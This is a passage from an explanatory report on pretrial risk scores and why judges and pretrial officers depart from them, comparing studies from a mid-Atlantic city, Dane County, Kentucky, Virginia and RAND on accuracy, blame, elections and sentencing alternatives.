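The table applies this to two invented judges. The third row uses the study's estimates for the city's score.

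| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants released | 69% | 95% |
| Misconduct among those released | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| Misconduct if the score had chosen the same share | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| Difference | 1.0 point worse than the score | 0.5 points better |

For every 1,000 defendants, Judge A's choices lead to about seven more people committing misconduct than the score's choices would, while Judge B's lead to about five fewer. A appears to be the better forecaster because fewer of the people A released committed misconduct, but A jailed 31% of defendants, which should have reduced misconduct even further.

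### Filling in the missing outcomes

The third row is difficult to estimate because some of the people the score would have released were in jail. Angelova and colleagues get around this selective labels problem by using the largely random assignment of cases to judges within a shift. The court runs day and night, and judges rotate through its shifts. Defendants' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they got a lenient judge.

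For people whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimate works as follows:

1. For each judge, calculate the share of these people the judge released.
2. Calculate the share of those released who committed misconduct.
3. Plot the 62 judges on a graph and fit a straight line through the points.
4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

If a judge released everyone in the group, every outcome would be visible, so the line's value at a 100% release rate estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. Suppose judges who released 90% of these people saw a misconduct rate of 13.0%, and judges who released 95% saw 13.4%. The line would then reach 13.8% at 100%, which is the study's actual estimate for this group.

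The researchers repeated these steps for nine possible cutoffs. If the city followed the score at the strictest cutoff, it would release 69% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 11.5%. Releasing everyone would bring the rate to 14.7%.

Like the Dane County method, this one doesn't assume that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would. That assumption would be poor here, because judges with similar release rates had quite different rates of misconduct among their defendants, so they must have been releasing different kinds of people.

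### Most judges did worse than the score

On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had released the same number of people by following the score. In a court that releases about 9,200 people a year, that is roughly 220 more people committing misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate about 300 additional offences.

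The number of judges who did worse is harder to estimate, because luck affects each judge's results. In the raw estimates, defendant misconduct was higher under 76% of judges than under the score. Adjusting for chance raised that share to 90%.

The correction is upward because luck can make judges who do worse than the score appear to beat it. If every judge were truly 2.4 points worse, for example, and luck moved each estimate by a few points in either direction, some would still appear to beat the score. The correction assumes that judges' true differences from the score follow a bell curve. A method without that assumption gives a similar figure, 92%.

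The 90% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true share could be as low as 78% or close to 100%. If it is 90%, about six of the 62 judges beat the score, but the data are too noisy to identify them reliably.

There is better evidence that judges differ in skill. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Each additional point in a judge's predicted misconduct rate relative to the score, based on the earlier half, was associated with a rate about 0.7 points higher in the later half. If the differences were only luck, the earlier results would not have predicted the later ones. This test shows that some judges are consistently better than others, but not that any of them consistently beat the score.

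The city's tool was also a fairly weak benchmark. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model from the same facts, and it lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points on average. 95% of judges did worse than that model.

### Whether a lottery would have done better

The study found that 69% of judges did worse than chance. If they had released the same number of people by lottery, fewer of those released would have committed misconduct. The researchers' own checks show that this result is much less secure than the comparison with the score.

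| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the score | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Line allowed to bend | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Felony cases | 78% | 14% |
| Other cases | 81% | 80% |

The lottery comparison depends on the misconduct rate for all defendants, including the riskiest. No judge released everyone, so estimating that rate requires extending the line beyond the data. At lower scores, there was generally at least one judge who released everyone, so the estimates there depend less on the line's shape.

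The researchers also tried extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assuming the best or worst about everyone else. The share of judges who did worse than the score stayed between 87% and 90%.

The main estimate also has an implication that is hard to believe. About 15.9% of released people committed misconduct, but the estimate for all defendants is only 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the 17% they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%:

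(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9

That would mean the judges jailed people who were much safer than those they released, even though the jailed group had higher scores on average. The 14.7% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the true figure were 15.7%, the jailed group's rate would be about 15%, close to the rate among released people. Even then, judges as a group would have done only about as well as a lottery.

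If the more lenient judges also chose better or ordered more supervision, misconduct would appear to rise less with release rates than it really does. The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants would then be too low, and the score would look better than it is.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released people would be lower than the rate its judges achieved. The number of people committing misconduct would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 arrested, because more people would be free to do so.

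### What the better judges did differently

To study how judges made their decisions, the researchers split them into a "high-skill" group of 19, who each had more than a 10% chance of being at least as good as the score, and a "low-skill" group of the other 43. Only about six judges are likely to beat the score, so many in the "high-skill" group probably don't.

People released by the high-skill group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than if release had been based on the score, and for the low-skill group it was 3.5 points higher. The first figure probably overstates the high-skill group's advantage, because the researchers used the same data to choose the group and to measure its results, and some of those judges were likely lucky.

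The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. Both imitations did slightly worse than the score. The rate of defendant misconduct was about 1.7 points lower under the high-skill judges than under their imitation, and about 2.8 points higher under the low-skill judges than under theirs.

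The groups therefore differed mainly in what they did when they departed from their usual pattern, presumably because of information that the tool leaves out. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such departures in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, decided between 2020 and 2025. Simple rules reproduced most decisions, but depending on the magistrate, 2% to 33% of cases fitted none of the rules that described that magistrate well.

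The researchers checked a sample of these cases against hearing records. Every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate had mentioned that were missing from the data. So a judge who breaks a pattern may well have a reason that researchers can't see. Manchanda and colleagues did not test whether those reasons predicted misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' departures seem to have made their choices worse.

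Some of the city's judges may have paid attention to the wrong details. Among people with similar scores and records, an out-of-state address lowered the chance of release by about 9 percentage points with low-skill judges and 3 points with high-skill ones, although it is a weak predictor of misconduct. A charge of violence against an adult predicts misconduct, but low-skill judges gave it less weight than high-skill judges did. These differences are only suggestive, because the researchers compared 21 characteristics and chance alone would produce about one such difference.

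The groups also attached different conditions to release. At the same score, high-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often. They ordered pretrial supervision more often, by 13 percentage points, and drug or alcohol treatment by 9.

This makes the high-skill judges' success harder to interpret. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, these judges may have reduced the risk posed by the people they released, rather than identified people who were already low-risk. The method counts both as accurate prediction. A court that wanted to copy these judges would need to know which explanation is right, because ordering more treatment is a different policy from giving judges more freedom to override the score.

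Angelova and colleagues also studied how judges' release decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case gave little information about the next defendants. Yet the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

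The low-skill judges accounted for the drop. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the working paper, shows their release rate about 12 points below normal two shifts after the event. High-skill judges showed no such drop, although the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. The misconduct rate among released people hardly changed, so the additional people the judges detained don't seem to have been the riskiest defendants.

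Good judges would be hard to pick out in advance. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, high-skill judges reported giving less weight than the others to race when setting money bail, and more to mental health, drug use and finances.

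### Whether judges had other aims

In this comparison, the only goal is less misconduct at a given release rate. That is more reasonable for the city's bail decisions than for sentencing in Virginia, because the city's bail judges may legally consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct.

A judge who cares more about preventing violence than missed hearings could still look unskilled if the analysis gives both equal weight. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the score. The figure was 94% when new violent arrests were the only outcome.

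Other judges might accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally, but that trade-off doesn't explain the low-skill judges' results. About a third of judges released white and non-white defendants with the same estimated potential for misconduct at more similar rates than the score would have. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps between these rates.

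Leniency towards young people, which Stevenson and Doleac found at sentencing, doesn't seem to explain the results. If it did, judges should have done much better when the researchers compared young defendants only with each other, but they didn't. In every group the researchers examined, whether defined by age, race, education or charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

These checks can't rule out every other motive. A judge might release a single parent despite expecting a missed court date, and the study would count that as a forecasting error. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by the same researchers, reports that judges facing reelection also change how they treat high-risk defendants, with little effect on misconduct. The safest conclusion is that most judges did worse than the score at the task the law gives them. Poor prediction is the most likely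 reason, but there may be others.

### When the defendant's money decides

The study counts anyone who got out before trial as released, and in 82% of its lenient overrides the defendant paid money bail. Judges ordered release without payment in about 17% of lenient overrides, or some 530 cases. This means they ordered release without payment for about 9% of the people the tool recommended detaining, compared with the study's 54% override rate for that group.

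Some of the other lenient overrides may have been failed attempts to detain. Suppose a judge wants to keep a man in jail and sets bail at $50,000, but his family raises the 10% deposit. The study records a lenient override, which counts against the judge's accuracy if the man is arrested again. Conversely, a judge might set bail at $1,000, expecting a woman to pay $100 and go home. If she can't find the money, the study records a harsh override that the judge never intended.

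Angelova and colleagues treat such cases as part of the judge's performance. Judges have to guess what a defendant can afford, since the report doesn't include that information, and a bad guess puts the wrong person in jail. Counting these cases is a fair way to assess the court's results, but misjudging a defendant's savings is a different mistake from misjudging their risk. A court could reduce the first kind of mistake by setting money bail less often, without making judges follow the score.

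Money bail does not fully explain the difference between high-skill and low-skill judges. At the same risk score, people released on money bail by high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 4.6 percentage points lower than those released on money bail by low-skill judges. Among people released without money bail, the gap was 2.9 points.

### Judges who follow release advice more often

A related study for the research organisation RAND examines what happens to defendants whose judges follow the tool more often. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, measured how often each judge granted release when the tool recommended it. About 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% more than 70% of the time.

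The area a judge represents and the judge's previous occupation and age all helped predict this rate. The judges' observed characteristics left half of the variation unexplained. When judges departed from the advice, it was often because they penalised a criminal record or a serious charge more heavily than the tool did.

Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate, yet recidivism rates did not differ. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller under judges who followed the advice more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, more people could go free without affecting public safety.

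That conclusion depends on which defendants the recidivism rate covers. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 20, and four of them commit new crimes. The lenient judge releases 60.

| If the judges have the same recidivism rate among | New offenders under the strict judge | New offenders under the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| People they released | 4 of 20 released | 12 of 60 released |
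| All defendants assigned to them | 4 of 100 assigned | 4 of 100 assigned |

In the first row, the lenient judge's decisions lead to three times as many new offenders, so equal rates would not mean the public is equally safe. In the second, the 40 additional releases lead to no additional offenders. RAND's summary refers to the rate for defendants "assigned to" the judges, which matches the second row and supports the conclusion about public safety.

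This result is surprising, because people in jail can't commit crimes outside it. Jail may only have delayed some crimes, or it may have made people more likely to offend once they got out. The lenient judges may also have had safer defendants. If crime is less serious in some areas, judges there will follow advice to release more often and see less recidivism, even if their choices are no better.

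Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* describes the study's methods as descriptive statistics and regression analysis. Regression can adjust only for differences between defendants that the data record. Without something like the mid-Atlantic city's near-random assignment, it is risky to assume that strict judges who behaved like lenient ones would get the same results.

The mid-Atlantic city shows a similar pattern, but only among people who were released. Judges who released 95% of defendants saw about the same misconduct rate among those they released as judges who released 70%. If that rate is 16% for both, misconduct rises from about 11 to 15 people per 100 arrested as the release rate goes from 70% to 95%. The RAND result is therefore more favourable to release, though the evidence for it is weaker.

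Neither pattern suggests that strict judges were good at finding the riskiest people to jail. If they had been, the people they released should have been noticeably safer than those released by lenient judges. But the RAND study doesn't compare judges with the tool at equal release rates, so it can't show which judges' overrides were better than the tool's advice.

### Why Dane County seems to disagree

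In Dane County, following the recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioner ordered, but in the mid-Atlantic city the score did better than most judges. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies set the score's cutoff at different points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's framework at its own cutoff, which was stricter than the commissioner's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff so that following the score would release the same share of people as each judge did. The city's own figures show how much the choice of cutoff matters. The table counts mistakes per 100 defendants, using the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.

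| | Released | Released and committed misconduct | Jailed but would have behaved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, on average | 83 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Score at the judges' release rate | 83 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Score at a stricter cutoff | 69 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Following the score at the judges' own release rate leads to four fewer mistakes than the judges made. At the stricter cutoff, it leads to three more, because so many people who would have behaved are jailed. The score ranks people equally well in both cases. A study that tested only the stricter cutoff, and counted both kinds of mistake equally, would have concluded that the judges were more accurate.

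The two findings are therefore compatible, although the table doesn't establish that the cutoff explains Dane County's result.

The studies also differ in other ways that could matter:

- The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and updated it several times, whereas the PSA is a national tool.
- The Dane County study classified people by the commissioner's order, not by whether they got out.
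- The city's main analysis combined missed court dates with new arrests, which the Dane County study kept separate.
- Dane County's results mostly describe one commissioner, who may have been unusually good or bad at this.

The data don't allow the same test in both places. The equal-release comparison needs many judges, including some very lenient ones, to show how defendants jailed by other judges would have behaved if released. Dane County had only one main commissioner. The Dane County method needs cases in which the judge decided without the score, but every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had it.

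## Why judges depart: interviews, surveys and elections

When researchers ask judges why they depart from a risk score, most point to something it leaves out, such as a loaded gun or a frightened victim. Their behaviour suggests that they also have other reasons. Judges up for re-election follow advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then return to their usual rate. Some judges also cite scores to defend decisions that might anger people. Some departures start with a pretrial officer, who can change the recommendation before the judge sees it.

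### What judges say the score leaves out

Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. They worked in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, and made up 44% of the judges then assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court.

The judges worried about whether others would accept their decisions as legitimate, and Esthappan groups these worries into three kinds. First, presiding judges expected them to get through long lists of cases with little time or information. Second, the law required them to impose the least restrictive conditions and also to protect the public. Third, voters and the press might blame them if a release went wrong.

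Time pressure made the scores more attractive. One judge said that when he had time to prepare, he looked for the reasons behind a high score, but when he came into court in a hurry, he went straight to the number. Another found very high and very low scores useful, but the middle ones much less so.

Judges told Esthappan that scores matter most when a judge knows little about the case. If so, showing judges the PSA should have changed more decisions in Utah, where they decided online from a few paragraphs, than in Dane County, where lawyers argued in court. Agreement with the PSA's recommendations rose by about six percentage points in both places when judges were shown it. The courts differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only a rough check on what the judges said.

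Judges set aside scores they thought were too high or too low for the case. One judge described refusing to impose the strict conditions recommended for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long criminal record had produced a high score. She also worried that scores ignored weapons and victims. Months later, Esthappan saw her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score and order the man detained because he had used a high-capacity magazine.

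*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports similar reasons from judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. In domestic violence cases, the judges wanted the victim's statement, the police report and any history of abuse. One judge was inclined to release people whom the tool rated very high risk for repeatedly missing court on public nuisance charges, because she thought jailing them was counterproductive.

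Some of these judges clearly knew relevant things that the score left out. But many overrides in gun cases look more like a rule about the charge than a response to the individual case. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, cite a journalist's review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges set bail for 98% of people charged with possessing a gun, although the tool recommended it in only about 5% of such cases. A judge who treats nearly everyone with the same charge alike isn't using much knowledge of each defendant. The rule might still be sensible if gun charges predict violence better than the tool's scoring implies, but the review didn't test that.

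What judges say about criminal records also fits poorly with how other judges decide cases. Many of the judges Esthappan interviewed distrusted high scores based on old convictions, which they saw as a possible stand-in for race or poverty. But in the decisions that Anwar and colleagues examined, judges who departed from release advice often penalised a criminal record more heavily than the tool did. The two studies cover different judges, but the interviews alone would give the misleading impression that judges mostly soften the tool's treatment of people with long records.

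Other judges doubted the tool itself. Judges in Esthappan's Southern court, who barely knew the officers preparing the scores, were more sceptical than those elsewhere. Several judges in the PSA cities wanted proof that the tool worked on local cases. One guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, where every judge had the score, did worse than the score alone, contrary to the common hope that people will do better with an advisory tool than either would alone.

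### Deciding first and consulting the tool second

DeMichele and colleagues interpret their interviews using a model that the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich proposed in 2007. In this model, a judge first makes a quick, intuitive decision based on patterns learned over years on the bench, and can then correct it through slower deliberation.

So far, "override" has meant a judge departing from the tool's recommendation, but in the model's name it means a judge correcting their own hunch. For example, a judge who is about to set cash bail might notice an unexpectedly low score, think again and follow the recommendation to release.

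DeMichele and colleagues did not test the model, but some of what judges told them fits it. The judges who liked the PSA most also tended to agree with its recommendations. They thought it would help younger colleagues, but in their own cases they saw it mainly as confirming decisions they had already made.

If judges work this way, they can often agree with the tool while relying on it little, because it affects a decision only when it contradicts the judge's first view and the judge reconsiders. In Dane County, showing the report reduced the number of disagreements with the recommendation by less than a fifth. However, the main commissioner looked at the failure-to-appear score first, so he may not have formed a view before reading the report. The report would also change few decisions if a judge started with the score but found that it added little to the criminal record.

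*What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2019) reports a national survey of judges and other court professionals in 30 jurisdictions. According to Esthappan, 63% of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16% said their decisions usually matched the recommendations even though they did not usually agree with the scores. Some may have deferred to the tool, and others may have reached the same result for their own reasons.

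The 79% is also high compared with court records. The median Kentucky judge, for example, overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. The gap may exist partly because these are different judges, and partly because people tend to remember the many easy cases in which nobody would have disagreed.

Some judges use the score to publicly justify decisions they have already made. One told Esthappan that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes explains a more lenient decision by pointing to the statute and the score. In the Midwestern court, hearings usually opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a judge departed from the score, the reasons followed a stock phrase beginning with "despite".

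Judges may have this habit whether or not the score affects their decisions. A judge who would have released a man anyway may mention the score only to placate the victim. The score then changes what the judge says but not the decision, so reliance is zero. Another judge may want to release him but not dare to without a score to point to. Both judges have the same opinion of the man, but in the second case the score caused the release. Albright estimates that Kentucky's recommendation increased non-financial release near the cutoff. If protection from blame is the reason, this suggests that the second case is fairly common.

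Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews support "selectively" better than "punitive", because the judge who most openly admitted using a score as cover was defending leniency. Interviews can't establish how often judges use scores selectively, and Esthappan did not measure how this affected releases.

### Officers who change the advice first

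A judge may also be responding to advice that someone else has altered. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work. Most were officers, supervisors and other agency staff, but 16 were public defenders and one was a judge. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers and attended bail hearings. The first 26 interviews covered 11 states, and the other 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the VPRAI.

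Virginia's officers may formally override the tool's recommendation if they explain why in writing. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of recommendations. An officer who wants to avoid the limit can leave the recommendation unchanged and add a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

Officers can also affect the score itself. The VPRAI adds points for lacking a job and for a history of drug abuse, and both leave room for judgement. Two officers in the same agency gave Riley different rules for who counts as employed. One required 20 hours of work a week, including informal work, and the other required 30 hours, excluding odd jobs. Another officer admitted altering these answers in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the alteration if it seemed justified.

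Riley calls all of these actions overrides and classifies them by four features:

- whether rules or conventions govern the action
- whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer
- whether judges or the public can see it
- whether it breaks an explicit rule

A written override scores high on the first three. A changed answer about drug use may leave no trace at all.

The classification omits motives by design, but several came up in the interviews. Some officers feared that a homeless heroin user would die if released, a danger the tool doesn't measure. Others were uneasy about a first arrest for a serious offence such as arson, because they had no record to go on. Many worried about being blamed. One officer opposed release in rape cases so that any release would be the judge's decision, saying "let the judge override me". One agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that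 the recommendations were computer-generated and did not reflect the staff's opinions.

These changes distort any count of judges' overrides. Suppose the tool, scored according to its rules, would recommend release for 100 people. Officers leave 90 of those recommendations unchanged, and the judge releases 81 of these people and detains nine. For the other ten, officers change an answer so that the tool recommends detention. The judge detains eight of them and releases two.

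| Compared with | Agreement | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation the judge received | 89 | 9 | 2 |
| The recommendation the tool should have produced | 83 | 17 | 0 |

A researcher with the court's records would normally see only the first row. It accurately shows how the judge responded to the recommendation on the page, but it does not show that eight people were jailed against the tool's proper recommendation. It also counts two releases as lenient overrides, although they followed that proper recommendation.

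Officers' formal overrides can have the opposite effect, making judges seem to depart from the tool independently when they are following an officer. This happens if the records keep the tool's original advice and the officer separately recommends detention. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended departing from the tool in roughly 3,000 cases, nearly always towards detention, and judges made about 3,800 harsh overrides. If judges usually accepted the officers' advice, most of these overrides followed an officer's recommendation.

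Override rates also leave out people who were never scored, although the scoring process may have harmed them. Virginia officers told Riley that jail staff, to avoid the trouble of arranging an interview, sometimes reported that the defendant had declined one. A public defender said that courts could hold a missing interview against the defendant.

Kentucky reduces this kind of variation by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres without an interview. Officers there still write reports that can steer a judge towards release or detention. Officers' discretion can also improve the advice, as when an officer corrects a misleading answer and so improves the score. Riley did not measure how often officers changed recommendations or whether the changes predicted misconduct.

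### Blame and the approach of an election

The judges Esthappan interviewed were far more afraid of releasing someone who then hurt a person than of detaining someone who would have behaved. Judges in the Southern court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, about not wanting to appear in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. Some judges denied that public opinion affected their decisions. One said she made her own, but went on to describe protesters on judges' lawns and online accusations of racism.

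Elections offer a way to test this, because a bad headline can hurt a judge more near a vote, and the date of the vote is known in advance. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* uses 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017. The researchers compare how the decisions of these 17 and the other 38 changed around the vote, assuming that both groups' decisions would have changed in the same way without an election.

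Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Over the whole period, judges who were and weren't up for re-election behaved almost identically. Both groups overrode the tool in 23% of cases, and they released 68% and 67% of the people it recommended detaining. An annual override rate would therefore not have shown the pre-election change.

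Fear of blame explains this pattern, since releasing someone the tool recommended detaining would be especially hard to defend during a campaign. Distrust of the tool explains it poorly, because judges had no obvious reason to trust the tool more in the weeks before an election than a few weeks later. A lasting habit doesn't explain it either.

The result is good evidence that elections affect decisions about high-risk defendants, but weaker evidence that judges were relying more on the tool. A judge who became stricter with anyone who had a long criminal record, without looking at the score, would also appear to follow more recommendations to detain. The result also comes from only 17 judges and one election year.

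Pretrial misconduct changed little, and the election study concludes that public scrutiny of this kind will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. That may be right, but the misconduct figures would hardly have changed even if judges had followed the tool sensibly. The tool recommended detention for 20% of defendants. If the release rate for this group fell by ten percentage points before the vote, judges would detain two more of every 100 defendants. If 30% of those extra detainees would have committed misconduct, the total would fall by only 0.6 per 100 defendants, or about five people in an average quarter, when the 17 judges heard fewer than 900 cases.

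### Other aims and missing alternatives

Some judges depart from recommendations because they have aims other than reducing misconduct. The clearest survey evidence concerns sentencing, where the law allows more such aims than at bail. Garrett and Monahan mailed a questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied. The questionnaire asked about the state's nonviolent sentencing score, which is used to recommend alternative sentences for low-risk people.

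About eight in ten judges thought that sentences for drug and property crimes should consider the risk of reoffending. About half said they always or almost always considered the score, and another third said they usually did. Yet Garrett and Monahan found that only 42% of people rated low risk received an alternative sentence in the 2016 fiscal year. The share ranged from 7% to 85% among individual judges.

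The judges may have described what they did accurately, since a judge can consider a score and still reject its advice. But their answers would be a very poor guide to how often they followed that advice. The survey was anonymous, which probably made the answers more candid but prevented the researchers from comparing each judge's answers with that judge's sentences.

Judges' main explanation was a shortage of alternatives to jail, such as drug treatment. Three-quarters rated the local supply as inadequate or almost non-existent, and about as many said that more alternatives would change their sentencing. Garrett and Monahan found some support for this in the records, which showed that judges imposed more alternatives in districts with more treatment.

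A shortage of treatment can't explain everything. Among low-risk people who received an alternative, 86% got supervised probation, 47% got jail instead of prison, and only 20% got drug treatment. (The figures overlap because many people received more than one alternative.) Judges gave alternatives to 941 people rated higher risk. If they had given those alternatives to low-risk people instead, the share of low-risk people receiving one would have risen from 42% to 70%. The number of alternatives was therefore not the only limit, although some of those places were no doubt in the wrong county or the wrong kind of programme, and judges may have had good reasons for leniency towards higher-risk people.

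Similar aims come up at bail hearings. A judge who wants a homeless defendant to get treatment may add conditions that the tool didn't recommend, and an officer who fears that a defendant will overdose may recommend jail. Both can accept the tool's estimate of misconduct and still depart from its recommendation, though the law doesn't always allow bail decisions to serve these aims.

### Habit, and the limits of each explanation

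Habit is hard to observe in interviews because people seldom give it as a reason, but there are hints of it. In cities that had used a different tool before the PSA, judges found it disorienting to lose factors they had long associated with risk. Virginia's training on its sentencing score was two slides in a 26-slide presentation for new judges. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state had introduced in 2020.

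The Virginia survey also asked about a rule that would make judges explain in writing why they had denied an alternative to someone rated low risk. Six in ten expected the rule to increase the use of alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it, so at least a quarter must have held both views. Several objected to the paperwork, which one estimated would take three to ten minutes per case. If a few minutes of writing would change a decision, the judge can't have had very strong reasons for it. Kentucky's experience suggests that the rule would need to require more than a two-word explanation such as "flight risk".

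Departures caused by habit should increase gradually as training and attention fade, as seems to have happened in Kentucky, whereas those caused by fear of blame should rise and fall with public scrutiny, as they apparently did around the election. Knowing why a judge departed doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular override was right, since a frightened judge may happen to detain someone dangerous and a judge with real knowledge of the case may misread it. The differences between more and less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that extra information helps some judges and misleads others.

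Fear of blame could explain many lenient overrides, even though judges are most exposed to blame when they release someone against advice to detain. Most of the people released this way in the mid-Atlantic city had paid money bail, so the judge could point to the bail amount as a sign of caution. Fear of blame is a weaker explanation for the few cases in which judges ordered release without payment against advice to detain. In those cases, a judge's knowledge of the defendant, or a different aim, is most likely to have mattered.
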